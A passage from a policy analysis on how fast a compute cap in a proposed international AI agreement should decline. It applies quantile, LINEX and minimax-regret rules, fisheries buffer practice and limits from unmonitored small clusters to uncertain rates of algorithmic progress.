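In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argued that regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids everything, and that people find the principle useful only because they look at some dangers and ignore others. A regulator who cut the cap as fast as possible whenever in doubt would make this mistake by ignoring lost medical advances and the chance that the treaty collapses. But the argument from unequal harms doesn't depend on such a rule. It rests on a comparison of the harms on both sides, which gives a finite ratio that can change with the evidence. Sunstein also accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators take the costs of those precautions into account.

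The cost ratio is the harm from a schedule that is too slow by a given amount, divided by the harm from one that is too fast by the same amount. For a rough calculation, suppose the schedule is too slow by 0.5 OOM a year for three years, an error close to one standard deviation of the wide distribution. Allowed effective compute then drifts up by 1.5 OOM, and with the uncertain cliff described earlier, the chance that the law permits a dangerous model rises by 53 percentage points. The Plan A essay's guesses are a 50% chance of a great future with a slowdown and 20% without one. If permitting a dangerous model is as bad as having no slowdown, it lowers the chance of a great future by 30 points, so the expected loss from the slow error is about 16 points.

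Cutting too fast is assumed to lose benefits worth one point. The total harm is that point plus the extra chance of collapse multiplied by the harm a collapse would do. A collapse would do 30 points of harm if the world returns to having no slowdown, or 50 if the overhang destroys any chance of a good outcome. A 50% chance of collapse in ten years implies about 19% in three. The table shows the ratio for different effects on the yearly risk of collapse (own calculations).

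| Effect of the fast error on the yearly risk of breakdown | Cost ratio if collapse is as bad as no slowdown | Cost ratio if the overhang makes collapse hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Rises by a quarter | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Doubles | 2.9 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Quadruples | 1.3 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |

Cutting too slowly is still the worse error in nearly every case. For the two errors to do equal harm, cutting too fast would have to more than triple the yearly risk of collapse even if collapse left no hope, and raise it more than fivefold if collapse were only as bad as having no slowdown. The table also leaves out the extra safety that a tight cap provides if the danger level is lower than expected, so it somewhat understates the case for fast cuts.

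Other assumptions can change the ratio just as much. If harm rises gradually and society can respond in time, cutting too slowly might do half as much damage, which would halve every figure in the table. If the agreement is unaffected, the ratio depends only on how much the lost benefits are worth. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future might value them at a tenth of a point, which gives a ratio of 160 to 1. Someone who cares mostly about people who are ill now might value them at five points, which gives about 3 to 1.

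A person who thinks AI is fairly safe by default could even conclude that cutting too slowly does less harm than cutting too fast. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% under a working cap and 10% without one, but 50% after a cap collapses, because of the overhang. If cutting too fast doubles the yearly risk of collapse, it does about three times as much harm as cutting too slowly (own calculation). But someone with these beliefs would have little reason to want a cap.

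Among people who share the worries behind MIRI's draft, ratios between about 2 and 7 seem the easiest to defend, because they assume that cutting too fast would seriously strain an agreement but might not destroy it. A ratio of 16 or more assumes that the agreement would be unaffected. That is hard to believe if the cap falls much faster than members think necessary. It is easier to believe if the cap falls only slightly too fast, since few governments would notice and none would leave a treaty over it. The ratio is therefore probably highest when the cap falls slightly faster than the true rate of progress requires, and lower when the cuts are harsher.

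## Choosing the rate from the ratio of the two costs

If lagging behind algorithmic progress does two to seven times as much harm as outrunning it by the same amount, the cap should fall faster than the best estimate of g. How much faster depends on the ratio of the two harms and on how uncertain the estimate is. Economists and statisticians have studied choices like this since the nineteenth century, usually for shops that must order stock before they know the demand, or for forecasters whose errors do more harm in one direction. Their rules also apply to a cap, but each assumes something different about how harm grows with the size of the error.

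### The quantile rule

Suppose that when the rate of algorithmic progress, g, exceeds the rate at which the cap falls, d, each OOM a year of lag does harm a. When d exceeds g, suppose each OOM a year of excess does harm b. The cost ratio is a/b, and a cap that falls at exactly the rate g does no harm by this measure.

Let F(d) be the probability that g is no higher than d, and consider raising d by a small amount ε. If g turns out to be above d, which has probability 1 − F(d), the lag shrinks and the regulator saves aε. If g turns out to be below d, the excess grows and costs an extra bε. Raising d is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

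a(1 − F(d)) = bF(d), so F(d) = a/(a + b)

The best decline rate is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile of g. With a cost ratio of 1:1 it is the median. With a ratio of 9:1 it is the 0.9 quantile, which leaves a 10% chance that algorithms improve faster than the cap falls.

Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a shop that buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80 and clears any leftovers in January for $40. The shop loses $25 in profit on each sale it misses and $15 on each leftover. It should therefore order enough to have at least a 25/(25 + 15), or 62.5%, chance of meeting all the demand. In the note's forecast, there is a 45% chance that demand is six ornaments or fewer and a 75% chance that it is seven or fewer, so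 the shop should order seven (own calculation). *The Newsvendor Problem* and Koenker's *Quantile regression 40 years on* (2017) both trace the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1888.

*Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended the method to quantities that depend on other variables. With enough data, a regulator could use this technique to estimate the 0.9 quantile of g, perhaps as a function of how fast training compute is growing. But there are far too few independent estimates of algorithmic progress, so the regulator has to start from a distribution based partly on judgement.

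The rule works for a distribution of any shape. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) points out that one only has to draw the cumulative distribution and read off the value where it reaches a/(a + b). Harm doesn't have to be proportional to the error in OOM either. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows that the same quantile is best whenever a lag does harm a[h(g) − h(d)] and an excess does harm b[h(d) − h(g)], where h is any function that never decreases. A regulator who measures errors in yearly factors instead of OOM therefore arrives at the same d. The length of the schedule doesn't matter as long as time multiplies both harms equally.

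A d chosen this way is a deliberately biased forecast of g. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, defends such forecasts against economists who treated any consistent bias as a sign of irrationality. In the records he discusses, nearly all forecasters had underestimated inflation and most had overestimated economic growth, but no one could tell from the errors alone whether the forecasters were mistaken or being careful. A regulator would face the same suspicion if its cap had, for several years, fallen faster than algorithms improved. It could answer critics more easily if it had published its distribution for g and its cost ratio separately, so that they could dispute either one.

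### The rate for each cost ratio

The table shows the results of applying the rule to the narrow and wide distributions (own calculations). For the narrow distribution, the halving time is again lognormal, and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.295, which reproduces the interval in Ho and colleagues' preprint. The wide distribution has a standard deviation of 0.545 OOM a year, the value before rounding.

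| Cost ratio, too slow to too fast | Quantile of g | Yearly fall in the cap, narrow distribution | Yearly fall in the cap, wide distribution | A cap of 10^24 FLOP after one year, narrow | A cap of 10^24 FLOP after one year, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 2.7 times | 10 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 3:1 | 0.75 | 3.3 times | 23 times | 3.0 × 10^23 | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| 9:1 | 0.90 | 4.2 times | 50 times | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^22 |
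| 99:1 | 0.99 | 7.1 times | 186 times | 1.4 × 10^23 | 5.4 × 10^21 |

The choice of distribution affects the rate more than the choice of cost ratio. Someone who trusts the wide distribution and thinks both errors equally bad should lower the cap faster than someone who trusts the narrow distribution and thinks lowering the cap too slowly is 99 times as bad as lowering it too fast. Under the narrow distribution, a tenfold cut each year would require a ratio of about 470:1. For ratios between 2 and 7, the rule cuts the cap by a factor of 3.1 to 4.0 a year under the narrow distribution and 17 to 42 under the wide one (own calculations).

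The expected harm from each mistake supports the same conclusion. Christoffersen and Diebold give the formula for a normal distribution with standard deviation s. At the best d, expected harm is

(a + b) × s × φ(z)

where z is the a/(a + b) quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. If the wide distribution is right and the true ratio is 9:1, a regulator who uses a ratio of 3:1 does 23% more expected harm than necessary. One who ignores the ratio and uses the central estimate does 2.3 times the minimum. One who uses the correct ratio with the narrow distribution does 4.3 times the minimum (own calculations).

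At 9:1, trusting the wide distribution when the narrow one is right adds less than a third as much expected harm as the opposite mistake (own calculation). A regulator who can't decide between the two distributions should therefore take the 0.9 quantile of a mixture of them rather than split the difference. If each distribution is equally likely to be right, this leads to a 29-fold cut each year. Even if the wide distribution has only a 20% chance of being right, the cut is about 10-fold, more than twice what the narrow distribution alone would require (own calculations). A high quantile of the mixture depends mainly on the probability of very fast progress, nearly all of which comes from the wide distribution.

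The figure of 186 times a year is much less reliable than the rest of the wide column. Anson Ho gave only an 80% interval for his judgement, and the 0.99 quantile lies far outside it, so the figure depends on the assumed bell shape. Suppose g instead follows a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails, and the 80% interval stays at 2 to 50. The answer at 3:1 then falls from 23 to 22 times a year, and at 9:1 it stays at 50, but at 99:1 it rises from 186 to about 510 (own calculations). Choosing a rate for a very high cost ratio therefore requires knowing the far tail of the distribution, about which there is almost no evidence.

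The rule can also be used in reverse to find the cost ratio that a proposed schedule implies. For someone who accepts the wide distribution, having the cap follow the 8.4-month halving time makes sense only if cutting too fast is about six times as harmful as cutting too slowly. Leaving the cap fixed makes sense only if cutting too fast is about 29 times as harmful (own calculations). Few people who support a cap would defend either ratio, so the calculation can be used to test whether a proposal fits its supporters' stated beliefs.

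### Harm that grows exponentially

The quantile rule treats a lag of 1 OOM a year as twice as bad as a lag of half an OOM. That may be too mild, because the effective compute a lagging cap allows grows exponentially. The economist Hal Varian introduced a cost function in 1975, in a paper on real estate assessment, that makes errors in one direction exponentially costly. Statisticians call it LINEX, short for linear-exponential. Apart from a scale factor that doesn't affect the choice of d, the harm is

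L = e^(c(g − d)) − c(g − d) − 1

For positive c, harm rises almost exponentially as the lag grows large and almost linearly as the excess grows large. When c is close to zero, the function is nearly the squared error, and the best d is the mean of g.

For a cap, a natural value of c follows from the length of the schedule. If harm grows in proportion to the allowed effective compute, which changes by a factor of 10^((g − d)T) in T years, c is 2.303 × T, or about 6.9 for a three-year schedule. The cost ratio under LINEX then depends on the size of the error. A lag of 0.1 OOM a year does 1.6 times as much harm as an equal excess, a lag of 0.5 does 11 times as much, and a lag of 1.0 does 168 times as much (own calculations).

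To find the best d, take the expected harm and set its derivative with respect to d to zero. This gives

e^(cd) = E[e^(cg)], so d = (1/c) × ln E[e^(cg)]

where E means the expected value. If g is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, E[e^(cg)] equals e^(cμ + c²s²/2), and the solution becomes

d = μ + cs²/2

Under LINEX, the extra speed above the mean is proportional to the variance of g, while under the quantile rule it is proportional to the standard deviation if g is normal. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the extra speed under LINEX and doubles it under the quantile rule. The table shows the results for three schedule lengths (own calculations). The narrow distribution isn't normal in g, so its column uses a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, 0.449 and 0.135 OOM a year.

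| Length of schedule | c | Yearly fall in the cap, normal version of the narrow distribution | Yearly fall in the cap, wide distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 3.0 times | 22 times |
| 3 years | 6.9 | 3.3 times | 107 times |
| 5 years | 11.5 | 3.6 times | 516 times |

Assuming exponential harm makes almost no practical difference under the narrow distribution, but under the wide one it soon leads to cuts that no government would accept. The five-year figure is the same, apart from rounding, as the earlier 550 times a year for the average five-year gain, and it depends just as heavily on the far tail.

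LINEX also gets the relation between the errors partly backwards. It assumes that the harm from a cut grows only slightly faster than in proportion to its harshness, but very harsh cuts may be the most likely to break the agreement. LINEX corrects a possible weakness in how the quantile rule treats a cap that falls too slowly, but it doesn't address this problem with a cap that falls too fast.

### When expected harm is infinite

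LINEX can't be used to choose a rate with the actual narrow distribution. If the halving time is lognormal, so is g, and E[e^(cg)] is infinite for every positive c. The density of a lognormal g falls roughly like e^(−(ln g)²/(2σ²)), where σ is the standard deviation of ln g. Since (ln g)² grows more slowly than g, e^(cg) eventually grows faster than the density shrinks. Changing d only multiplies the expectation by e^(−cd), so the expected harm is infinite for every finite d, and the rule can't rank a slow schedule against a fast one.

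Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found the same problem in decisions about global warming. In the usual economic models, an extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people, and its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman considered what happens if extreme warming could drive consumption that low. He called a distribution, such as the lognormal, fat-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than exponentially, so that expectations such as E[e^(cg)] are infinite. His "dismal theorem" implies that, with fat-tailed uncertainty and no limit on losses, a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption has infinite expected value. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything it now has to reduce the risk.

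Assuming a normal distribution does not really avoid the problem. Weitzman showed that if a quantity is normal but people have to estimate its standard deviation from a limited number of observations, their forecast follows a Student-t distribution, which is fat-tailed. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expectation stays infinite for any finite number of them. The wide distribution has a finite LINEX answer only because the calculation treats its standard deviation of 0.545 as known, although that figure comes from one researcher's judgement.

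Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, replied that the value of extra consumption may become very large, but that an infinite value makes little sense. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 20°C is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% under the fat-tailed one. With no limit on the value of extra consumption, its expected value is 13 times today's under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one. With a limit, both expected values are finite, and depending on the limit, the thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one. In one of his examples, the value jumps to about 500 times today's at 15°C of warming and stays there at higher temperatures.

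Weitzman had anticipated this reply, and his own model includes a limit based on how much people will pay to reduce the risk of death. He argued that the limit makes the result finite but doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the limit, which nobody can estimate well. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution is important but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

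An example with the narrow distribution supports both sides. If the harm is the three-year LINEX harm and rates of progress above a chosen maximum are ruled out, the best d is 3.5 times a year with a maximum of a million times a year, about 20 with a maximum of ten billion, and about 190 with a maximum of a trillion (own calculations). Rates this high are absurd, and the narrow distribution gives all rates above 3,000 times a year a combined probability of less than one in a trillion. They still determine the best d, as Weitzman warned.

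Unlike the climate economists, a regulator setting a cap has some basis for choosing a maximum rate of progress. Weitzman accepted that strong prior knowledge about the extent of the damage solves the problem. Forethought's highest estimate of the remaining efficiency gains is 16 OOM. Even if all of those gains came within three years, the rate would be about 5.3 OOM, or 220,000 times, a year (own calculation). A maximum near that level brings the LINEX answer under the narrow distribution back to 3.5 times a year, only slightly above the normal version's 3.3. The infinity is a good reason to avoid using a lognormal distribution with exponential harm, but it doesn't justify cutting the cap as fast as possible.

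The quantile rule avoids the difficulty as long as harm is linear. A lognormal g has a finite mean, so the expected harm is finite. Koenker notes that small changes elsewhere in a distribution hardly affect its quantiles, whereas the tails strongly affect its average. If the fastest 1% of the wide distribution were moved to a billion times a year, the best d at a ratio of 9:1 would still be 50 times a year.

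### Choosing without a probability distribution

Some regulators may not accept any single distribution for g, because the studies disagree so much and share so many weaknesses. They might agree only that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold a year. They would then cut the cap 50-fold a year if they planned for the worst case, and only 2-fold if they planned for the best. Minimax regret is a compromise between these extremes, which is why inventory researchers have used it, according to *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness* (Chen and Xie, 2020).

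Regret is the harm that the regulator could have avoided by knowing g in advance. Here it is just the harm from the lag or excess, since a perfectly matched cap does none. For each d, the regulator looks up the largest regret that any rate in the range could cause, and then picks the d for which this largest regret is smallest. If the range runs from L to H in OOM a year, the worst lag causes regret a(H − d) and the worst excess causes regret b(d − L). Raising d reduces one and increases the other, so the best choice makes them equal:

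d = (aH + bL)/(a + b)

For a range of 2 to 50 times a year, L is 0.30 and H is 1.70. At a cost ratio of 9:1, d is 1.56 OOM, or about 36 times a year. At 1:1 it is 10 times a year, at 3:1 it is 22, and at 99:1 it is 48 (own calculations). These rates are close to those from the quantile rule under the wide distribution when the cost ratio is low, but lower when it is high, because minimax regret never gives a rate outside the range.

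The method still requires the judgements about probability that the regulator hoped to avoid. Its formula gives the a/(a + b) quantile of a distribution in which all rates between L and H, measured in OOM, are equally likely. The regulator also has to choose the ends of the range. In Ho's review for Epoch AI, the error bars on published estimates of pre-training progress run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. With that range and a 9:1 ratio, the answer rises from 36 to about 170 times a year. Almost all of the change comes from raising the top of the range, since lowering only the bottom to 1.1 gives 34 (own calculations). The regulator therefore has to decide which fast rates are too unlikely to count.

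Minimax regret can use partial knowledge of a distribution. Perakis and Roels (2008), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, derive order quantities for sellers who know only some features of demand, such as its mean and variance, or that its distribution is symmetric. A regulator could similarly accept Ho's central estimate but not the bell-shaped distribution. When only a range is known, though, minimax regret is most useful as a check. If its answer were very different from the quantile rule's at a moderate cost ratio, the choice of rate would depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. For the wide distribution, the two answers are not very different.

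### Which rule fits a threshold danger

If a model becomes catastrophic above a known level of effective compute, none of these rules describes the harm accurately. Suppose the danger level is 1 OOM above the starting cap and the schedule lasts three years. A lag of up to a third of an OOM a year then does no harm, and any larger lag permits the full catastrophe. Only the chance of crossing the danger level matters, and a regulator can also limit that directly with a safety margin.

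But nobody knows the danger level, and this uncertainty smooths out the jump. With the uncertain cliff used earlier, the chance that the law permits a dangerous model rises almost linearly, from 16% with no drift to 84% after 2 OOM of drift (own calculations). Beyond that it flattens, since it can't exceed 100%. Expected harm from a lag is therefore roughly linear at first and then levels off, whereas under LINEX it rises ever faster. The quantile rule is the better approximation, at least if the catastrophe is about equally bad however far the model is above the danger level.

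A more exact calculation gives faster cuts than the quantile rule. Suppose a lag of half an OOM a year for three years does five times as much harm as an equal excess. Under the wide distribution, the quantile rule cuts the cap by a factor of 34 a year. Replacing the straight line with the full curve for the chance of a dangerous model raises this factor to 45. Under the narrow distribution, the same change raises it from 3.7 to 5.9 (own calculations). The factor rises mainly because a falling cap also makes up for a starting level that may already be too high, which the quantile rule ignores. Starting the cap lower would deal with that problem more directly.

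The harm from cutting too fast may not be linear either, since harsh cuts put more strain on the agreement. If each unit of excess beyond half an OOM a year does twice as much harm as a unit below it, the quantile rule gives a cut of about 25-fold a year instead of 34-fold. With both corrections, it gives about 30-fold (own calculations). The corrections largely cancel out here, but might not under other assumptions. A cap of 10^24 FLOP that fell 30-fold or 34-fold a year would reach the draft's monitoring limit of 10^22 FLOP in about 16 months (own calculation). After that, enforcement would limit the schedule more than the cost ratio.

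## How large a safety margin to build in, and where

The decline rate chosen by the cost-ratio rules does not depend on how far below the danger level the cap starts. A regulator could instead begin with a promise, such as keeping the chance that the law permits a dangerous model at or below 10% for five years. Keeping that promise requires a safety margin. The regulator can widen the level margin, M, by starting the cap lower, or add a rate margin by lowering the cap faster than the central estimate of g.

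### From an acceptable risk to a decline rate

Since a level margin lasts M/(g − d) years when g is greater than d, the cap fails before the end of a schedule of T years if

g > d + M/T

Let e be the largest chance of failure that the regulator will accept. The chance that g exceeds d + M/T stays at or below e as long as d + M/T is at least the 1 − e quantile of g. Writing that quantile as Q, the slowest decline that keeps the promise is

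d = Q − M/T

With no level margin and e at 10%, this is the same as the quantile rule for a cost ratio of 9:1.

Suppose the danger level is 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, 2 OOM above the starting cap in the running example, and the promise is at most a 10% chance of reaching it within five years. The margin then allows effective compute to grow by M/T = 0.4 OOM a year. The 0.9 quantile of the narrow distribution is 0.63 OOM a year, so the cap has to fall by 0.23 OOM a year, a factor of 1.7. The 0.9 quantile of the wide distribution is 1.70 OOM a year, so the cap has to fall by 1.30 OOM a year, a factor of 20 (own calculations).

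The choice of distribution matters as much here as it did for the cost ratio. A regulator who trusted the narrow distribution and cut the cap 1.7-fold a year would have a 75% chance of failure if the wide one were right. Cutting it 20-fold a year would make failure almost impossible if the narrow distribution were right, but the cap would be far tighter than necessary (own calculations).

Ten per cent is also a high value for e. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that governments routinely guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. Passing the danger level isn't the same as extinction, so e can reasonably be higher than the tolerable chance of catastrophe. Lowering e to 1% raises the yearly cut to 2.8-fold under the narrow distribution and 74-fold under the wide one (own calculations). The 74-fold figure again depends on the far tail, so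 it deserves little weight.

### A lower start or a faster fall

If the cap starts M below the danger level and falls by d each year, it is M + dT below that level by year T. Better algorithms, improving by g a year, have by then covered gT of that distance. Only the sum M + dT matters for the risk at the end of the schedule. But a level margin (a larger M) is fixed and has to last the whole schedule, while a rate margin (a larger d) grows every year. The table shows the yearly cut that keeps the chance of failure at 10% for pauses of different lengths (own calculations).

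| Length of pause | Narrow, margin of 1 OOM | Narrow, margin of 2 OOM | Wide, margin of 1 OOM | Wide, margin of 2 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | no cut needed | no cut needed | 5 times | no cut needed |
| 2 years | 1.3 times | no cut needed | 16 times | 5 times |
| 5 years | 2.7 times | 1.7 times | 32 times | 20 times |
| 10 years | 3.4 times | 2.7 times | 40 times | 32 times |

Without a level margin, the cap would fall 4.2-fold a year under the narrow distribution and 50-fold a year under the wide one, however long the pause. A level margin of 2 OOM can replace the schedule of annual cuts in a one-year pause, but over ten years it only reduces the 50-fold annual cut to 32-fold.

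The weakness is clearer when a pause runs longer than planned. The 1.7-fold schedule under the narrow distribution has a 10% chance of failing within five years. If the governments leave it running, the chance reaches 51% by year ten, because the cap was falling more slowly than the central estimate of g and the level margin had been making up the difference. The 20-fold schedule under the wide distribution falls faster than the central estimate, and its chance of failure rises only from 10% to 18% (own calculations). Scher and colleagues expect that a halt may have to last for decades, so a pause could realistically overrun its plan.

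One advantage of a level margin over a rate margin is that it protects against a danger level that is lower than expected. If the danger level is uncertain by a standard deviation of 1 OOM, the starting cap must be at least 1.3 OOM below the best estimate to keep the risk on the first day under 10%, however fast the cap then falls (own calculation). After five years the same uncertainty matters much less, and allowing for it raises the 20-fold cut under the wide distribution only to 22-fold (own calculation).

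Sudden advances are another reason for a level margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. They worry that the next change of this size could come with little warning. Such a change would use up 0.86 OOM of margin at once (own calculation), and a rate margin may not have grown that large in its first year. Covering both this jump and the uncertainty about the danger level takes about 2.1 OOM, close to the 2 OOM in the example. If a longer pause needs more protection than that, it is better to add it to the rate.

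The rate margin also restricts training less. If both kinds of margin give the same protection in year T, the level margin tightens the cap by the full amount from the first day, while the rate margin tightens it by only half as much on average (own calculation). But the looser cap carries more risk early on. With no level margin, any g above d would breach the danger level immediately.

The draft agreement relies on a level margin alone. Scher and colleagues say that 10^24 FLOP leaves "some breathing room and a buffer against algorithmic progress". But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines the agreement taking effect in one to two years. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, that wait would use up 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of the margin, so negotiators need to calculate M for the date the agreement takes effect.

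### How US fisheries compute a buffer

Officials rarely derive a safety margin from a stated probability, but US fisheries managers do it every time they set a catch limit. Under a 2006 revision of the main fisheries law, eight regional councils must set yearly limits for the stocks they manage. Scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, meaning the catch that corresponds to fishing at the rate with the highest long-term yield. The council then chooses P*, the chance it will accept that the permitted catch turns out to be above the true overfishing limit. The rest is a quantile calculation:

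permitted catch = estimated overfishing limit × exp(σz)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate, on a natural-log scale, and z is the P* quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is negative when P* is below 50%. Scientists decide σ and the council decides P*, so disputes over the evidence stay separate from disputes over how much risk to take.

The difficult part is estimating σ. Every stock assessment reports a margin of error, but that figure assumes the assessment's model is right. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) instead measured how much successive assessments of the same stock disagreed about the same years, using 81 assessments of 17 stocks off the US west coast. The typical error reported within an assessment was 18%, while the variation between assessments was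 37%.

They give the example of Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied stocks on that coast. Fifteen assessments over 18 years put its 1985 spawning stock anywhere between 1.2 and 5.9 million tonnes. Shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, had one of the smallest reported errors, 9%, but the largest disagreement between assessments. Most of that disagreement arose when scientists revised their assumption about which fish the gear catches. The original interval for the eight-month halving time was too narrow for a similar reason, since it was calculated on the assumption that one equation was correct.

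The resulting buffers are modest. With σ at 0.36, a P* of 40% puts the permitted catch 9% below the estimated overfishing limit. The Pacific council chose a P* of 45% for its data-rich stocks, which gives a buffer of 4%. For stocks with less data, it doubled or quadrupled σ, reasonably assuming that less data can't make an estimate more certain. With σ doubled and P* at 40%, the buffer is 17%.

Ralston and colleagues called their σ a lower bound, and later work supported them. Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019), in *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment variation*, compared projections of the overfishing limit rather than past estimates of the stock, which the earlier method had used. In one-year projections that allowed for random variation in the number of young fish, the spread was 0.45 for the overfishing limit and 0.32 for the spawning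 stock. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) raised σ for data-rich stocks from 0.36 to 0.50 and added 7.5% of that starting value for each additional year since the last assessment. At a P* of 45%, the buffer therefore grows from 6.1% in the first year to 10% in the tenth.

Researchers could estimate the uncertainty in g in the same way. The four estimates pooled earlier centre on 6 times a year, and their central values have a standard deviation of 0.37 OOM. That is nearly three times the 0.135 OOM in the narrow distribution, which uses the error that the best-known study first reported. For fish, the equivalent ratio was about two. Using the wider spread in the five-year example gives a yearly cut of about 7-fold (own calculations). Like the fisheries figure, this spread is a lower bound,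 because it ignores the error within each study and the gains after pretraining that these studies mostly miss.

### Where the comparison with fish breaks down

A regulator who copied the method should not copy the councils' tolerance for risk. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019) suggests basing the limit on at least a 50% chance of avoiding overfishing, and councils don't go far beyond that. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2024) raised P*, the accepted chance of overfishing, from 40% to 45% for two species, including shortspine thornyhead, for 2025 and 2026. Under the quantile rule, a P* of 40% to 45% means treating overfishing as only 1.2 to 1.5 times as bad as catching too little. With no level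 margin, applying the same tolerance to the wide distribution would cut a compute cap 12-fold to 14-fold a year, barely more than the central estimate of 10-fold (own calculations).

That tolerance makes sense for fish because managers can usually correct a mistake. One year of overfishing does limited damage, and stocks become depleted mainly when it continues. Limits that are too strict are also easy to fix. In January 2026, an emergency rule raised that year's limits for three species, including shortspine thornyhead, after new projections showed more fish than expected (Federal Register 2026). A regulator can't correct a compute cap that was too loose as easily as one that was too strict. A closer model for caps that are too loose may be the US rule for marine mammals, which Ralston and colleagues mention. That rule uses the 20th percentile of the latest abundance estimate to set how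 many animals people may kill or remove before managers must act.

Fisheries scientists also have far better evidence. They assess the same stocks repeatedly with similar methods, though Ralston and colleagues admit that the assessments aren't independent, because each reuses much of the previous one's data. Estimates of g are few, measure different things and share most of their compute figures.

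The largest difference is how fast the uncertainty grows. In the council's formula, σ for a data-rich stock rises from 0.22 OOM in the first year to 0.36 in the tenth. Under the wide distribution, the uncertainty about allowed effective compute is 0.55 OOM after one year and 5.5 after ten (own calculations). A fisheries buffer is a fixed margin that managers recalculate every year or two, so it only has to cover a short period. Frequent reviews of a compute cap would likewise shorten T.

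Fisheries managers add a second buffer where they can't track the catch reliably during the season. For some fleets that catch yelloweye rockfish, for example, the National Marine Fisheries Service sets a target below the legal limit. Inspectors will also be unable to see some AI training, and a lower legal cap may not help there.

### The limit set by clusters nobody watches

A falling cap eventually covers training runs too small for inspectors to find. The 16 H100 chips that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

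The 20-fold schedule worked out above lowers the cap to that level after 18 months. After five years the cap would be about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in 20 seconds (own calculations). No inspector could enforce a cap that low, so the promised 10% risk means little for the last three and a half years.

Even 10^22 FLOP is an optimistic estimate of the level below which a cap can't be enforced, because it assumes that a hidden run lasts only a week. The table shows how much compute the same 16 chips can deliver in longer runs, and how soon a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP falls to that amount (own calculations from Scher and colleagues' figures, which assume low-precision arithmetic at half the rated speed).

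| Length of hidden run | Training compute | Cap falls 2.7-fold a year | Cap falls 10-fold a year | Cap falls 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 1.0 × 10^22 | 4.7 years | 2 years | 14 months |
| 30 days | 4.1 × 10^22 | 3.2 years | 17 months | 10 months |
| 90 days | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.1 years | 11 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 5.0 × 10^23 | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |

A two-year run would reach the full 10^24 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says a run that long would be unprecedented and thinks someone might detect it. But larger clusters could also escape notice. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about four months (own calculation).

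Below the floor, a lower cap still restrains companies that train in inspected data centres, and most of the world's AI computing power is in such places. It does nothing about someone who is willing to break the law on a small cluster. What that person can achieve depends on better algorithms and has nothing to do with d. If D is the danger level and U is the largest run that can stay hidden, both in FLOP, a hidden run becomes dangerous after

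t = log₁₀(D/U)/g years

With D at 10^26 and U at 10^22, the distance is 4 orders of magnitude. The chance that better algorithms cover it within five years, regardless of the schedule, is 64% under the wide distribution and 2% under the narrow one (own calculations).

The same distance limits how much margin a regulator can build in. M + dT can't usefully exceed log₁₀(D/U), since beyond that point the cap is lower than anyone can enforce, but keeping the promise requires M + dT to be at least QT. Both conditions hold only if

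T ≤ log₁₀(D/U)/Q

In the example, a cap can keep the risk at 10% for a pause of at most 2.4 years under the wide distribution and 6.4 years under the narrow one. If a hidden run can last a year, these limits fall to 16 months and 3.7 years (own calculations). Dividing the margin differently between the cap's starting level and its rate of decline doesn't change them. For instance, starting at 10^23 FLOP lowers the required cut from 20-fold to about 12-fold a year, but the cap then reaches 10^22 FLOP after 11 months instead of 18 (own calculation).

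These limits depend heavily on the assumed danger level. If it were 10^28 FLOP, the 2.4 years would become 3.5 (own calculation). The limits also assume that whoever trains in secret can get the latest methods, which is likely as long as researchers publish them.

### When chip controls and research limits must carry the load

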